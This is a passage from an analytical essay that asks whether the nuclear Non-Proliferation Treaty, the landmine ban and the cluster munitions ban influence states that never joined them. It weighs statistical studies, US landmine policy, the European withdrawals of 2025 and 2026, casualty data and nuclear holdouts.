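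That is a large difference, and Bressler calls the study the most advanced attempt of its kind. He still doubts that statistics can establish the treaty's effect. He imagines one government that never wanted the bomb and joins because it gives up nothing by doing so. Another wants the bomb, joins reluctantly under pressure from allies, then finds that inspections make a weapons programme too risky. Both appear in the data as members without a bomb. The treaty restrained only the second government, which has every reason to hide that it ever wanted the bomb.

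Fuhrmann and Lupu try to tell such governments apart by estimating their willingness to join. This works only as far as willingness shows in observable behaviour, and a government that wants nuclear weapons will try to hide it. Their tests showed that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. Selection is therefore less likely to explain the whole difference, but it could still explain a good part of it.

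Bressler also describes a government that inherits NPT membership from predecessors with different views and can't leave without alarming other countries. Such cases are useful because the leaders bound by the treaty didn't choose to join it. A researcher could ask whether governments with nuclear ambitions behave differently when a previous government has already joined. There are few such governments, though, and their ambitions are hard to document.

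He suggests that the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", an economists' term for a causal question that no feasible research could answer. His ideal experiment would rerun history without the NPT and compare each country's conduct in the two worlds. A good second choice would be a lottery that assigned countries to membership at random. Neither experiment is possible, but the first would be better for measuring indirect effects because only it includes a world with no treaty.

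### When the treaty also changes the non-members

Suppose that Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching worked perfectly, so that their members and non-members would have behaved alike if the NPT had never existed. Three rates then matter, each a yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons:

- m, the rate among members, which they estimate at 1.14%;
- n, the rate among non-members while the treaty exists, which they estimate at 6.65%;
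- c, the rate among all these states if there had been no treaty, which nobody knows.

The treaty reduces the members' rate by c − m and the non-members' rate by c − n. A negative result means that it raised the rate. The study, however, measures n − m, which is 5.51 percentage points. The three differences fit together as follows:

n − m = (c − m) − (c − n)

The measured gap is therefore the reduction among members minus the reduction among non-members. It equals the treaty's effect on members only if the treaty did not affect non-members. The table shows what the same gap would mean under four possible no-treaty rates. The 8%, 5% and 1% rates are invented for illustration, and 6.65% is the no-treaty rate if the treaty did not affect non-members.

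| Rate with no treaty (c) | Change among members | Change among non-members | The 5.51-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.86 points lower | 1.35 points lower | Understates the benefit to members |
| 6.65% | 5.51 points lower | None | Is correct for members |
| 5% | 3.86 points lower | 1.65 points higher | Overstates the benefit to members |
| 1% | 0.14 points higher | 5.65 points higher | Suggests a benefit where the treaty did harm |

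At 8%, the treaty also restrained non-members, perhaps because suppliers refused to sell them nuclear equipment or because they expected condemnation. The more it restrained them, the smaller the gap between members and non-members, and the weaker the treaty looks. Vaccine trials can have the same problem. If most of a town takes a vaccine, the disease spreads less and unvaccinated people also fall ill less often, so comparing the two groups understates the vaccine's benefit.

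If the rate without the treaty would have been 5%, the treaty made non-members more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A government might do this because it resents a rule that lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to others. Comparing members with non-members would then overstate how much the treaty restrained members, because the gap would include the increase among non-members. The treaty would still lower the overall rate as long as members made up more than about 30% of states. The NPT, with more than 190 members, is well above that threshold, but a treaty that few states joined might not be.

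The 1% case is far-fetched for the NPT, but it shows that comparing members with non-members isn't enough to establish that a treaty helped at all.

Matching is never perfect, so selection has to go back into the calculation. Let c(m) be the rate that the states which joined would have had without the treaty, and c(n) the rate for the states that stayed out. Then:

n − m = [c(m) − m] − [c(n) − n] + [c(n) − c(m)]

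The last bracket is the selection effect, the difference between members and non-members that would have existed without the treaty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without the treaty the joiners would have had a rate of 4% and the others 8%, a difference of 4 points. If the treaty lowered the members' rate by 2.86 points and the non-members' rate by 1.35, the gap would still be 5.51 points. A researcher who attributed the whole gap to the treaty's effect on members would estimate that effect at nearly twice its true size and miss the effect on non-members.

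Bressler's lottery would remove the selection effect, because chance would decide who joined. But states that lost would still be in a world with an NPT, facing the same cautious suppliers and the same risk of condemnation. The lottery would therefore let us measure the effect of joining once the treaty exists, but not the effect of the treaty's existence on states outside it, which is what an estimate of indirect effects needs.

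The no-treaty rate therefore has to be estimated from other sources, and those available are weak. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Bressler's companion essay, cites President Kennedy's 1963 warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them in 1963, and only five more have them today. Kennedy's number can serve as a rough estimate of a world without the treaty, but he was describing a danger he wanted to prevent. Alliances, cost and technical difficulty also held countries back. Projecting the trend from before 1970 would be more systematic, but only a handful of countries had nuclear programmes then, so small changes in the data would alter the result.

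### What a review of 224 studies can detect

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work is discouraging. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 they judged to be of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended, but treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian law and the environment did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results in those four fields, which fits the argument Downs and colleagues made in 1996.

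These results should lower expectations about direct effects, and they conflict with any valuation that assumes a new security treaty will work as written. They are much weaker evidence about effects on non-parties. A study that compares states that ratified a treaty with states that did not uses the non-parties as its baseline, so it can't detect any effect on them. A study that follows only members before and after they join can't either. Combining dozens of such estimates makes the average more precise but still doesn't measure the effect on non-parties.

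Detecting an indirect effect would require studying non-parties. A study could track their conduct from before the negotiations to well after the treaty took effect, or compare non-parties that depend heavily on members for trade and weapons with others that don't.

The missing comparison could lead Hoffman and colleagues to understate or overstate treaties' effects. If a humanitarian treaty improves the conduct of members and non-parties by similar amounts, comparing the two groups will show no effect. For trade agreements, the comparison may instead overstate the effect. When two countries remove tariffs on each other's goods, their importers may stop buying from a third country that was previously cheaper. Trade between the members rises while the outsider's exports fall, and a simple comparison adds the outsider's loss to the members' gain. The positive results for trade may still be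 right, since careful studies can allow for such diversion. The possibility of understatement is also not evidence that the weak results elsewhere conceal large benefits to outsiders.

Hoffman and colleagues also conclude that effective treaties work more through socialization, in which officials learn from one another and absorb shared expectations, than through slower legal processes. Officials from non-parties can take part in some of this when they attend meetings as observers, train with allied forces or work with foreign colleagues who treat the rule as normal. If socialization is how treaties work, they could plausibly influence non-parties too. Non-parties would then be a less reliable comparison group, because the influence that researchers want to measure would be present in both groups. However, the finding concerns effective treaties, most of which were about trade and finance,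 so it only suggests what a weapons ban might do.

### Better evidence

Comparing members with non-parties can't settle whether a treaty has an indirect effect, so other kinds of evidence are needed. Timing is the easiest to check. If a state changed its conduct before anyone had proposed a treaty, the treaty can't have caused the change, as with the American moratorium on landmine exports. A change shortly before a state joined is ambiguous, as the argument over Article VIII shows.

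A treaty's influence is in one way easier to detect in non-parties than in members. A member chooses when to join, and may join because its policy has already changed, but a non-party doesn't choose when other governments bring the treaty into force or when its main arms supplier ratifies. If several non-parties change their conduct soon after such dates, and the ones most dependent on members change most, the treaty becomes a more likely explanation. It also helps to compare a similar weapon that no treaty covers, because an army that cuts back on both weapons equally is probably short of money or has changed its tactics.

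Restraint is better evidence of a treaty's influence when the state gives something up. This applies the idea of depth to states that never signed. To show what a state gave up, an analyst should look for evidence from before the decision, such as a purchasing plan, a request from field commanders or the price of the next best weapon. A non-party that pays twice as much for a substitute while its generals object has given up something measurable, but the analyst must still connect the decision to the treaty and rule out other pressure.

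That connection may appear in records of private deliberation, such as cabinet minutes, legal advice and diplomatic cables. But an official may cite a treaty to win an argument that is really about money. And if the norm has become a habit, nobody may mention the treaty, so its absence from the records would be weak evidence that it had no influence. Governments also tend to release such papers decades later, if ever, and the secretive governments that matter most to a weapons ban release the fewest.

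Deterrence is especially hard to document. As Bressler points out in CSIS's companion essay, inspections may persuade a government never to start a weapons programme, and a programme that never starts leaves little evidence. Case studies may therefore miss some of a treaty's successes, which justifies widening the uncertainty around an estimate of the treaty's influence but not raising the estimate itself.

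Survey experiments allow random assignment, which the historical record does not. A researcher could ask 2,000 people in a non-party whether their army should use a banned weapon in a described battle, and tell a randomly chosen half that most other countries have outlawed it. If support is lower in that half by more than the margin of error, the information caused the difference. The same experiment on military officers or legislators would be more informative about policy, but they are harder to recruit. In either case, the experiment randomises only a reminder of the treaty. All the respondents have grown up in a world where the ban exists, so the survey can't show what support would be without it. The survey also measures opinions about an imaginary battle, which governments may ignore in a real one.

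A state's conduct after withdrawing from a treaty can help distinguish constraint from screening. If a state wanted a weapon for years, did without it as a member, and acquired it soon after leaving, that suggests membership had been holding it back. But if it left because a new threat had made the weapon attractive, the threat explains both the departure and the acquisition, and the treaty may never have restrained it. North Korea withdrew from the NPT three years before its first nuclear test in 2006, but it had been pursuing weapons covertly while still a member. Its withdrawal is therefore better evidence that it found inspections inconvenient than that the treaty had restrained it.

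A state that leaves a treaty and still doesn't use the weapon it bans may feel bound by the norm, or it may not have needed the weapon yet. The years after a withdrawal are therefore worth recording even when nothing seems to happen.

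## Landmines and cluster munitions: what non-signatories did

The landmine ban became the standard example of a treaty that influences outsiders because several countries with the world's largest armies refused to join but, for about twenty years, used, sold and made far fewer mines. That record has worsened since 2022. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions (bombs, shells and rockets that scatter many smaller explosives) is a second test, and many of the same countries have stayed out of it.

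### The favourable record

Adam Bower gathered the main figures in a 2015 article with the same title as his later book. Fifteen governments used antipersonnel mines in 1998, but only about two a year did in later years. About 34 states exported mines before the ban, but he found no confirmed transfers by any state after 1997. At least 50 states had produced mines, and 12 still had the capacity. Governments outside the treaty tended to deny using mines or to endorse the goal of eliminating them. Several, including China, have voted for the UN General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty.

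The fall from 50 mine producers to 12 includes both treaty members and states outside the treaty. Most of the states that stopped making mines joined, so any influence the treaty had on their decision is a direct effect. Earlier reports by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines named only four non-parties that had stopped: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. If 12 others kept producing mines or reserved the option, then four of 16 producers outside the treaty stopped, which is a real change but proportionally much smaller than the overall fall.

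The fall in use is also hard to attribute to the treaty. Angola, for example, was laying mines in 1998 and ratified the treaty in 2002, but its civil war ended that same year. Angola would probably have laid few mines afterwards even without the treaty.

The American, Russian and Israeli moratoria on mine exports all began before the 1997 treaty, so the treaty can't have caused them. It may have influenced Russia's later decision to extend its moratorium, which was announced in 1994 and originally set for three years. The end of exports looks like the best evidence that the treaty affected outsiders, since non-parties could legally have kept selling to one another. But mines are so cheap that a government loses little money by not selling them.

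### American policy since 1991

Bower describes the United States as having signed the treaty, but it never did, so its restraint was never a signatory's duty.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1991 | US forces use mines on a large scale for the last time, in the Gulf War |
| October 1992 | The United States stops exporting antipersonnel mines |
| May 1998 | President Clinton sets a goal of joining the treaty by 2006 if the armed forces find substitutes |
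| February 2004 | President Bush drops that goal. He keeps self-destructing mines for use anywhere and gives up longer-lasting ones after 2010 |
| June and September 2014 | President Obama ends production and purchases, then limits use to the Korean peninsula |
| January 2020 | President Trump allows self-destructing mines anywhere |
| June 2022 | President Biden restores the Korean limit and promises not to export mines |
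| November and December 2024 | The Biden administration announces two transfers to Ukraine |
| December 2025 | The Department of War drops the geographic limit again |
| March 2026 | US forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran from the air |

The United States began limiting its use and exports of landmines before there was a treaty, and its army had practical reasons to do so. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that some American commanders in the Gulf War had been reluctant to lay mines because they could slow or injure their own troops. Minefields are also of limited use to an army that expects to advance quickly with control of the air.

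The treaty might explain why the restraint lasted and what form it took. In its policies of 1998, 2014 and 2022, the American government measured its conduct against the treaty. In 2022 it promised not to help anyone, outside the Korean context, with "any activity that would be prohibited by the Ottawa Convention", as the Campaign quotes it. When a non-party writes its policy in a treaty's terms, the treaty has at least influenced the policy's content. A purely military explanation would not predict such wording.

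It is less clear that the treaty changed what American forces did. Between January 2020 and June 2022 they had permission to use self-destructing mines anywhere and apparently used none. The treaty may still have restrained them indirectly, through allies and public opinion. But the simpler explanation is that commanders had no occasion to use mines, in which case the stricter policies before and after this period didn't prevent any use.

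The policy first clearly conflicted with a military demand in Ukraine. Less than two and a half years after promising not to export mines, the same administration sent them to a country that had joined the ban. American officials stressed that these mines relied on batteries and would become inert within weeks, and that Ukraine had agreed not to use them where its own civilians lived. This justification fits Bower's theory that a government outside a ban will still defend its actions by appealing to the older principle of protecting civilians. The principle influenced which mines the United States sent, but it did not stop the transfer.

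The evidence from Iran is uncertain. Researchers found images indicating that American forces may have used Gator, an air-dropped mine system, in or near populated areas, according to the Campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2026*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The mines they identified were antivehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not prohibit. Gator can also scatter antipersonnel mines, so the images don't rule out a use that the treaty would have banned. The White House refused to comment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

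The treaty may still have helped prolong American restraint, since it seems to have given one side in American politics a standard to work towards, which the other side then set aside.

### Governments and armed groups in civil wars

The American case can't show how governments behave when they are fighting at home and have an immediate use for mines. In *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* (2018), Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues studied such governments and the armed groups they were fighting. The groups can't join the treaty, but since 2000 the nongovernmental organisation Geneva Call has invited them to sign a "deed of commitment" with similar terms. Groups that sign promise not to make, use or transfer antipersonnel mines, and accept visits to check compliance.

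The study covers conflicts in regions where Geneva Call was working, including ones in Colombia, Turkey, India, Myanmar, Sudan and Somalia. The data run from 2000 at the earliest to 2009, and each observation pairs one government with one armed group in one year. The researchers first compared mine use by governments that had and had not joined the treaty, controlling for factors such as earlier mine use, democracy and whether fighting was under way. They then estimated mine use jointly with both sides' decisions to sign, to correct for selection much as von Stein did in her study of the IMF.

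| Effect estimated | Simple comparison | With signing decisions modelled |
|---|---|---|
| Government joins the treaty, on its own mine use | −0.647 (0.230) | −0.547 (0.440) |
| Armed group signs the deed, on its own mine use | 0.042 (0.305) | −1.015 (0.466) |
| Government joins the treaty, on the armed group's mine use | 0.507 (0.138) | 0.804 (0.343) |

A negative estimate means less mine use. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure uncertainty. An estimate usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice the size of its standard error.

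The study by Gleditsch and colleagues doesn't establish whether joining the treaty restrained governments. They conclude that the treaty's effect on governments disappears once they account for selection, but that is too strong, because the estimate fell by only about 15% while its standard error nearly doubled. Plausible values now range from a reduction about twice as large as the original estimate to a modest increase.

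Correcting for selection had the opposite effect for armed groups. Groups that signed the deed at first appeared no different from the others, but once the researchers modelled the decision to sign, signatories used significantly fewer mines. The researchers suggest that signing is a rare chance for a rebel group to gain international recognition, or that such groups are especially exposed to monitoring. Selection still matters in individual cases. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement, for example, had already stopped using mines when it signed in 2001.

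An armed group's promise may also influence the government it is fighting. In the researchers' model, a government loses reputation if the rebels renounce mines and it does not. Sudan's government joined the treaty two years after the rebels signed the deed. In the data, governments signed the treaty in 3 of 37 cases where a group had already signed the deed and in 5 of roughly 150 where none had, but eight signatures are too few to support a firm conclusion.

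Armed groups were more likely to use mines when their government had joined the treaty. This could be displacement, the movement of a banned activity to actors the treaty doesn't reach. A government's promise not to lay mines doesn't make them less useful to its opponents. But the data include all improvised explosive devices, even those set off by remote control, which the treaty does not ban, so part of the increase may involve weapons other than banned mines.

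Governments in the sample used fewer mines as the worldwide number of ratifications rose, even after accounting for whether each government had joined. This is what we would expect to see if the treaty also restrained governments that had not joined. But the number of ratifications is the same for every country in a given year, and it only went up during the period. Anything else that reduced mine use over those years, such as a change in tactics, would produce the same result.

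The sample also leaves out the United States, Russia and China, and it includes a government several times in the same year if that government faced several armed groups. The main comparison is between members and non-parties, so it would miss a norm that restrained both.

### Fewer wars between states, and other weapons

The rarity of big wars between states from the late 1990s to 2021 could also account for much of the decline in mine use, because armies lay their largest minefields to defend a border or a front line. Some non-parties did lay mines when such a war threatened. India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during a military standoff in 2001 and 2002, after the treaty had come into force.

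The shortage of such wars is only part of the explanation. Civil wars remained common, and governments can use mines in those too, as Myanmar's armed forces do, yet the number of governments laying mines stayed low. This part of the record best supports Bower. A sceptic could reply that government forces in civil wars usually want to move freely through rebel territory, and that rebels gain most from blocking the roads.

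Armies may also have found better alternatives to antipersonnel mines. Sensors, drones and accurate artillery can stop soldiers on foot without leaving behind explosives that someone has to remove. The Latvian commander made this argument in 2024 when he said his forces had more efficient weapons. Militaries elsewhere on Russia's border expressed similar views. The Campaign reports that the Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that Estonia did not currently need to leave the treaty to defend itself.

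The war in Ukraine has weakened this explanation. Both armies have large numbers of drones, and both still use antipersonnel mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Ukraine has used mines dropped by drones and mines made with 3D printers. Here newer technology has added to the use of mines, rather than replacing them, by making them easier to produce and lay.

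If substitutes were the main reason for restraint, armies should also have lost interest in antivehicle mines, which the Mine Ban Treaty leaves legal. Comparing how quickly non-parties cut back on the two types would help test this, but Bower's figures cover only antipersonnel mines.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

*Landmine Monitor 2026* came out in November 2026. The table shows its findings beside Bower's and adds trade figures from the previous year's edition.

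| Measure | Before the ban or in 1998 | Bower, 2015 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments using antipersonnel mines | 15 | About 2 a year | Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine |
| States exporting them | 34 | No confirmed transfers | Two US transfers to Ukraine; Iran advertised mines for export |
| States producing them or able to | At least 50 | 12 | 15 outside the treaty, plus Ukraine |

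Government use has more than doubled from its low point but is still well below its 1998 level. Four of the five users are non-parties, and Russia has used mines on a much larger scale than the others. In Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026), the Campaign attributes the contamination in Ukraine to the most extensive mine use in decades. Rationalists would have predicted this. Russia had stayed outside the treaty, and it laid mines from the start of a major war in which they were useful.

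Human Rights Watch (2026) lists 15 mine producers, up from the 12 that the Campaign counted a year earlier, four of them active. Part of the increase reflects new intentions to produce or acquire mines. Five of the 15 (India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea) are apparently producing or developing mines. The other ten keep the option open or plan to acquire them.

Poland has announced the largest plans of any former member. It intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, and production could begin as early as the end of 2026. By comparison, 94 countries have destroyed about 55 million under the treaty since the 1990s. The National also reports that Polish officials have raised the prospect of exporting mines to allies. In December 2025 a deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said that Ukraine was "absolutely a priority" after Poland's own needs, according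 to Common Dreams' *Poland to Weaken Global Treaty by Making Landmines for Eastern Border* (2025). If Poland exports mines, it will end the near-complete halt in trade that Bower described.

Ukraine, by contrast, is still a member of the Mine Ban Treaty and can't lawfully leave while it is at war. In July 2025 it claimed to suspend the treaty, citing Russia's extensive use of mines, but the ban applies in all circumstances, including against an enemy that uses them. The United States had begun supplying Ukraine with antipersonnel mines about eight months earlier, so Ukraine had already broken the treaty when it claimed a right to suspend it.

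Some countries moved in the other direction. Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict, and the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025. Lebanon is the more interesting case because its government gave up an option it might want while facing fighting on its own territory. The two Pacific states had no apparent use for mines, so their joining is little evidence of how strong the norm is.

### Two readings of the European withdrawals

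Finland and Poland, which Bower had used as examples of the norm taking hold, had both left the Mine Ban Treaty by February 2026, along with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Both had stayed outside its obligations for years, Finland by not signing and Poland by not ratifying, before becoming members in 2012. Their joining had seemed to show that the pressure on holdouts was working, even on states close to Russia.

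A sceptic would conclude that the norm had never taken hold. The five governments accepted the ban while a Russian attack seemed unlikely and left when one seemed possible. They had taken part in treaty meetings, voted for the annual UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines in Ukraine, but this did not make them willing to give up the weapon themselves. Leaving also seems to have done them little political harm. The UN Secretary-General, at least 22 members and the group of African states expressed concern, but the Campaign describes other members' public reaction as relatively muted.

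Supporters of the treaty can answer that it had restrained these governments for years. Finland reported that it finished destroying its stockpile of about a million mines in 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea. It then kept to the ban for more than three years after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine. A government that cared only about military usefulness would surely have kept the mines. When the five left, they gave notice and waited the six months, though they could have bought mines secretly.

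Finland intends to produce one million mines starting in 2028, roughly the number it destroyed. If Finland had come to want mines less during its membership, we would expect it to plan for fewer or none. The treaty therefore probably constrained Finland only while it was a member, without changing how many mines it thought it needed once it was free to have them. This is evidence against a deeper change in attitudes that would keep a state from acquiring mines after it left.

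The new threat makes this inference less certain. Finland might have lost interest in mines by 2020 and regained it because of the war in Ukraine. The Finnish military's 2022 statement that mines were not critical fits that account, although officers rarely contradict a treaty that their government still supports. Finland's prime minister said in April 2025 that the country faced no immediate military threat and wanted to be able to prepare for a changing situation.

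Poland's argument relied on Ukraine's experience. Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a member of the Polish parliament's defence commission, said that the Ukrainians had used almost three million antipersonnel mines on the border at the start of the invasion and had greatly delayed the Russians. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports her claim without supporting evidence, and the Campaign described the scale of Ukraine's mine use as unclear. According to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026), Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International replied that nobody had presented data showing that these mines stopped Russian troops. He said that military experts credited a whole series of barriers.

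If Ploszka is right, Poland left the treaty for a weapon whose value nobody had demonstrated. A modest and uncertain advantage would then have been enough to outweigh the stigma, which would be a worse sign for the norm than a departure under clear military necessity.

The five also differ in what they have done since leaving. Poland is preparing to produce mines, and Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have said they intend to develop or acquire them. Human Rights Watch does not list Estonia in either group, so Estonia appears to have announced no such plans. It is too early to credit the norm against mines for this, because all five have been outside the treaty for less than a year.

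Finland's years of membership may also have prevented few injuries. No war was fought on Finnish soil during that time, so even a full stockpile would probably have stayed in storage. Restraint has most of its humanitarian value in wartime, and these countries left before a war tested whether they would keep to the ban.

### Why casualty totals are a poor measure

The number of people killed or injured by mines rose for the third year in a row in 2025, to at least 6,929. News reports often judge the treaty by this number, which is important in itself but a bad guide to whether governments still respect the ban.

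The total covers all landmines and explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells. In 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 recorded casualties, or about a quarter. Improvised mines caused a third. The rest involved other explosives or unidentified devices. Most of these casualties could therefore have occurred even if governments were following the norm against antipersonnel mines.

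Casualties also depend on where people go. Syria's rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025, mainly because civilians returned to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government. That increase of 587 is about 90% of the worldwide increase of 650. In Myanmar, where the army and its opponents are still laying mines, recorded casualties fell from 2,029 to 1,891, so the country figures don't support The National's claim that new mines there partly caused the global increase. Myanmar's figures may understate the harm, though, since observers can't record every injury in a war.

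This delay can also work in the treaty's favour. If members clear old minefields, casualties fall even when non-parties lay as many mines as before. That benefit comes from the treaty's clearance obligations and donors' money, not from outsiders changing their conduct. Thirty-nine of the 54 countries and areas with casualties in 2025 belong to the treaty, but this is due more to old contamination and armed groups than to breaches by their governments.

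Long-term comparisons are also unreliable. Common Dreams cites a fall from around 25,000 casualties a year in 1999 to 5,757 in 2023. The earlier figure appears to be an estimate of everyone harmed, while the later one counts recorded cases, so some of the apparent improvement may come from this difference.

Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines reflect the norm against mines more closely than other casualty figures do. They tripled between 2020 and 2024, to the highest number since 2011, but this includes people killed or injured by mines laid decades ago. Confirmed new use, production, transfers and purchases are more direct evidence of what governments are choosing to do, and most of these have increased since 2022.

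### Cluster munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008 and in force since 2010, is modelled on the mine ban. Some of the small explosives in a cluster munition may not go off when they land, and these can act like landmines for years. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia and Latvia never joined.

The clearest changes outside this treaty came from companies. In 2015 Singapore's ST Engineering announced that it no longer designed, produced or sold cluster munitions or antipersonnel mines. Norway had kept the company out of its state investment fund since 2002 because of its mine production. Singapore belongs to neither treaty, so no national ban forced the decision. The Singaporean government, however, still hasn't ruled out producing antipersonnel mines, and the Campaign kept Singapore on its list of producers in 2025.

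Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop. Earlier that year, the White House had held up deliveries of Textron's weapon to Saudi Arabia, which was using cluster munitions in Yemen. Textron cited falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. Both reasons probably mattered. The treaty may have contributed to that climate, but reports of civilian casualties in Yemen could have had the same effect without it. The stigma against cluster munitions seems to have extended even to Textron's weapon, which the company had designed to leave few unexploded parts and defended as a safer alternative.

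Both cases fit the idea that a firm will drop a small weapons business to protect its reputation with investors and customers. They are limited evidence, though, because a firm gives up little when it drops a product with few buyers.

The American government's record on cluster munitions resembles its record on mines. In June 2008, within a month of the treaty's adoption, the Pentagon decided that after 2018 it would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their explosives unexploded. The timing suggests that the negotiations influenced the decision, since a less strict standard gave the government an answer to calls for a total ban. But in November 2017 the Pentagon dropped the requirement before it took effect, because it did not have enough replacements.

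In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary artillery ammunition. Russia had already used cluster munitions widely in the war, and Ukraine had used some. American officials said that their shells failed to explode much less often than Russia's, and that Ukraine had promised not to fire them into cities and to record where it used them. Britain, Canada and Spain, all parties to the ban, distanced themselves from the decision. None of them imposed a noticeable penalty, and the shipments continued into 2024. The United States first sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines in 2024, after it had learned how mild its allies' objections to cluster munitions were.

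Margarita Petrova's *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019) argues that campaigners for both bans relied heavily on praise as well as shaming, which encouraged governments to compete for a reputation as humanitarian leaders. This helps explain why middle-sized countries took the lead. It also suggests that campaigners could praise partial steps in countries outside the treaties, such as ST Engineering's announcement or Obama's 2014 limits on mines. But a state can earn such praise only while it is moving towards the ban, and praise offers little to a government that has decided it needs the weapon.

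Cluster munitions are still being used. The mine-clearance charity MAG (2026) lists nine countries where they are believed or suspected to have caused new contamination in 2025 and 2026. Six are outside the treaty (Cambodia, Iran, Israel, Myanmar, Russia and Ukraine) and three are members (Afghanistan, Lebanon and Mali). The list records where the munitions landed, and whoever used them may have come from elsewhere, so it doesn't show how many non-parties used them.

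Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025. It had said that it never used, produced or stockpiled the weapon, so its fifteen or so years of membership are a good example of a treaty that doesn't change what a state does. It left because it wanted to be able to use cluster munitions if Russia attacked. Twelve days after the withdrawal took effect, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland recommended leaving the mine ban. The first departure may have made the next ones easier, or the governments may have been responding to the same threat. Estonia, Latvia and Poland had long held a similar position on cluster munitions, having never joined that treaty.

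## Nuclear weapons: restraint inside and outside the treaties

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although Kutchesfahani (2018), in *The NPT at 50*, estimates that more than 50 could have tried to build them. She credits the NPT with creating a norm against doing so. Even if she is right, most of this restraint is compliance by the treaty's members, so any part of it that the treaty caused is a direct effect rather than an indirect one. Japan, Germany and South Korea, for example, could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but have kept their promise under the NPT not to.

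Few states have stayed outside the treaty or broken it, so the nuclear evidence on indirect effects is thin.

### The states outside the Nonproliferation Treaty

| State | Time outside the NPT | What it did while outside |
|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Tested in 1974 and 1998; has an arsenal |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tested in 1998; has an arsenal |
| Israel | Never joined | Built an arsenal that it neither confirms nor denies |
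| South Africa | Until 1991 | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| Argentina | Until 1995 | Secretly built a uranium enrichment plant, but no bomb |
| Brazil | Until 1998 | Secretly enriched uranium, but built no bomb |
| North Korea | Since 2003 | Tested six times between 2006 and 2017 |

All three states that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty built nuclear weapons, and so did the one that left. This is partly because states that wanted the weapons were more likely to stay out or leave, but the treaty did not stop outsiders who were determined to build them. If it influenced them, it changed how they built the weapons and what they gave up to do so.

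Israel has never acknowledged its nuclear arsenal. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding that Israel would keep its weapons hidden and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. That July, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had written that the United States should at least try to keep Israel's possession of the weapons from becoming an accepted public fact. The new treaty made secrecy more valuable, because Arab governments would have been harder to persuade to join if Israel had announced a bomb. Israel also had its own reasons to stay silent, including the risk that Egypt would seek a bomb in response. At most, the NPT helped keep secret an arsenal that Israel had anyway.

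Staying outside the NPT made it harder for India to buy reactors and fuel. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes, and exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that let inspectors into all their nuclear facilities. Non-nuclear members of the NPT already had to do this, so the rule mainly hurt India, Pakistan and Israel. The rule held back India's civilian nuclear industry but did not stop its weapons programme, and in 2008 the suppliers exempted India.

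Argentina and Brazil look more like successes, but the NPT played little part in their restraint. Kutchesfahani recounts that an Argentine ambassador called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". Civilian governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the two countries then opened their nuclear plants to each other. They set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, years before either joined the NPT. The export controls that developed around the treaty may have made matters worse for a time. When the United States restricted its nuclear exports in 1978, Argentina's nuclear chief cited the loss of supply to justify an enrichment plant.

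South Africa is the best example of the NPT influencing a state that had not joined. President F. W. de Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, and Kutchesfahani reports that he considered membership a prerequisite for this. His government dismantled its bombs before it joined. The treaty gave it a recognised way to show that it had changed, although the sanctions it wanted to end were over apartheid. There were also other reasons to disarm. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and some white officials may not have wanted a Black-majority government to inherit the bomb. Anyone estimating the treaty's effects should also avoid counting this case twice, once as influence on an outsider and once as a benefit of membership, because it was the prospect of joining that attracted South Africa.

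France, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992 but promised in 1968 to act as if it had joined. Despite this promise, it agreed in the 1970s to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants that could extract plutonium for bombs. Neither sale went through, largely because of American pressure.

### Competing explanations of restraint

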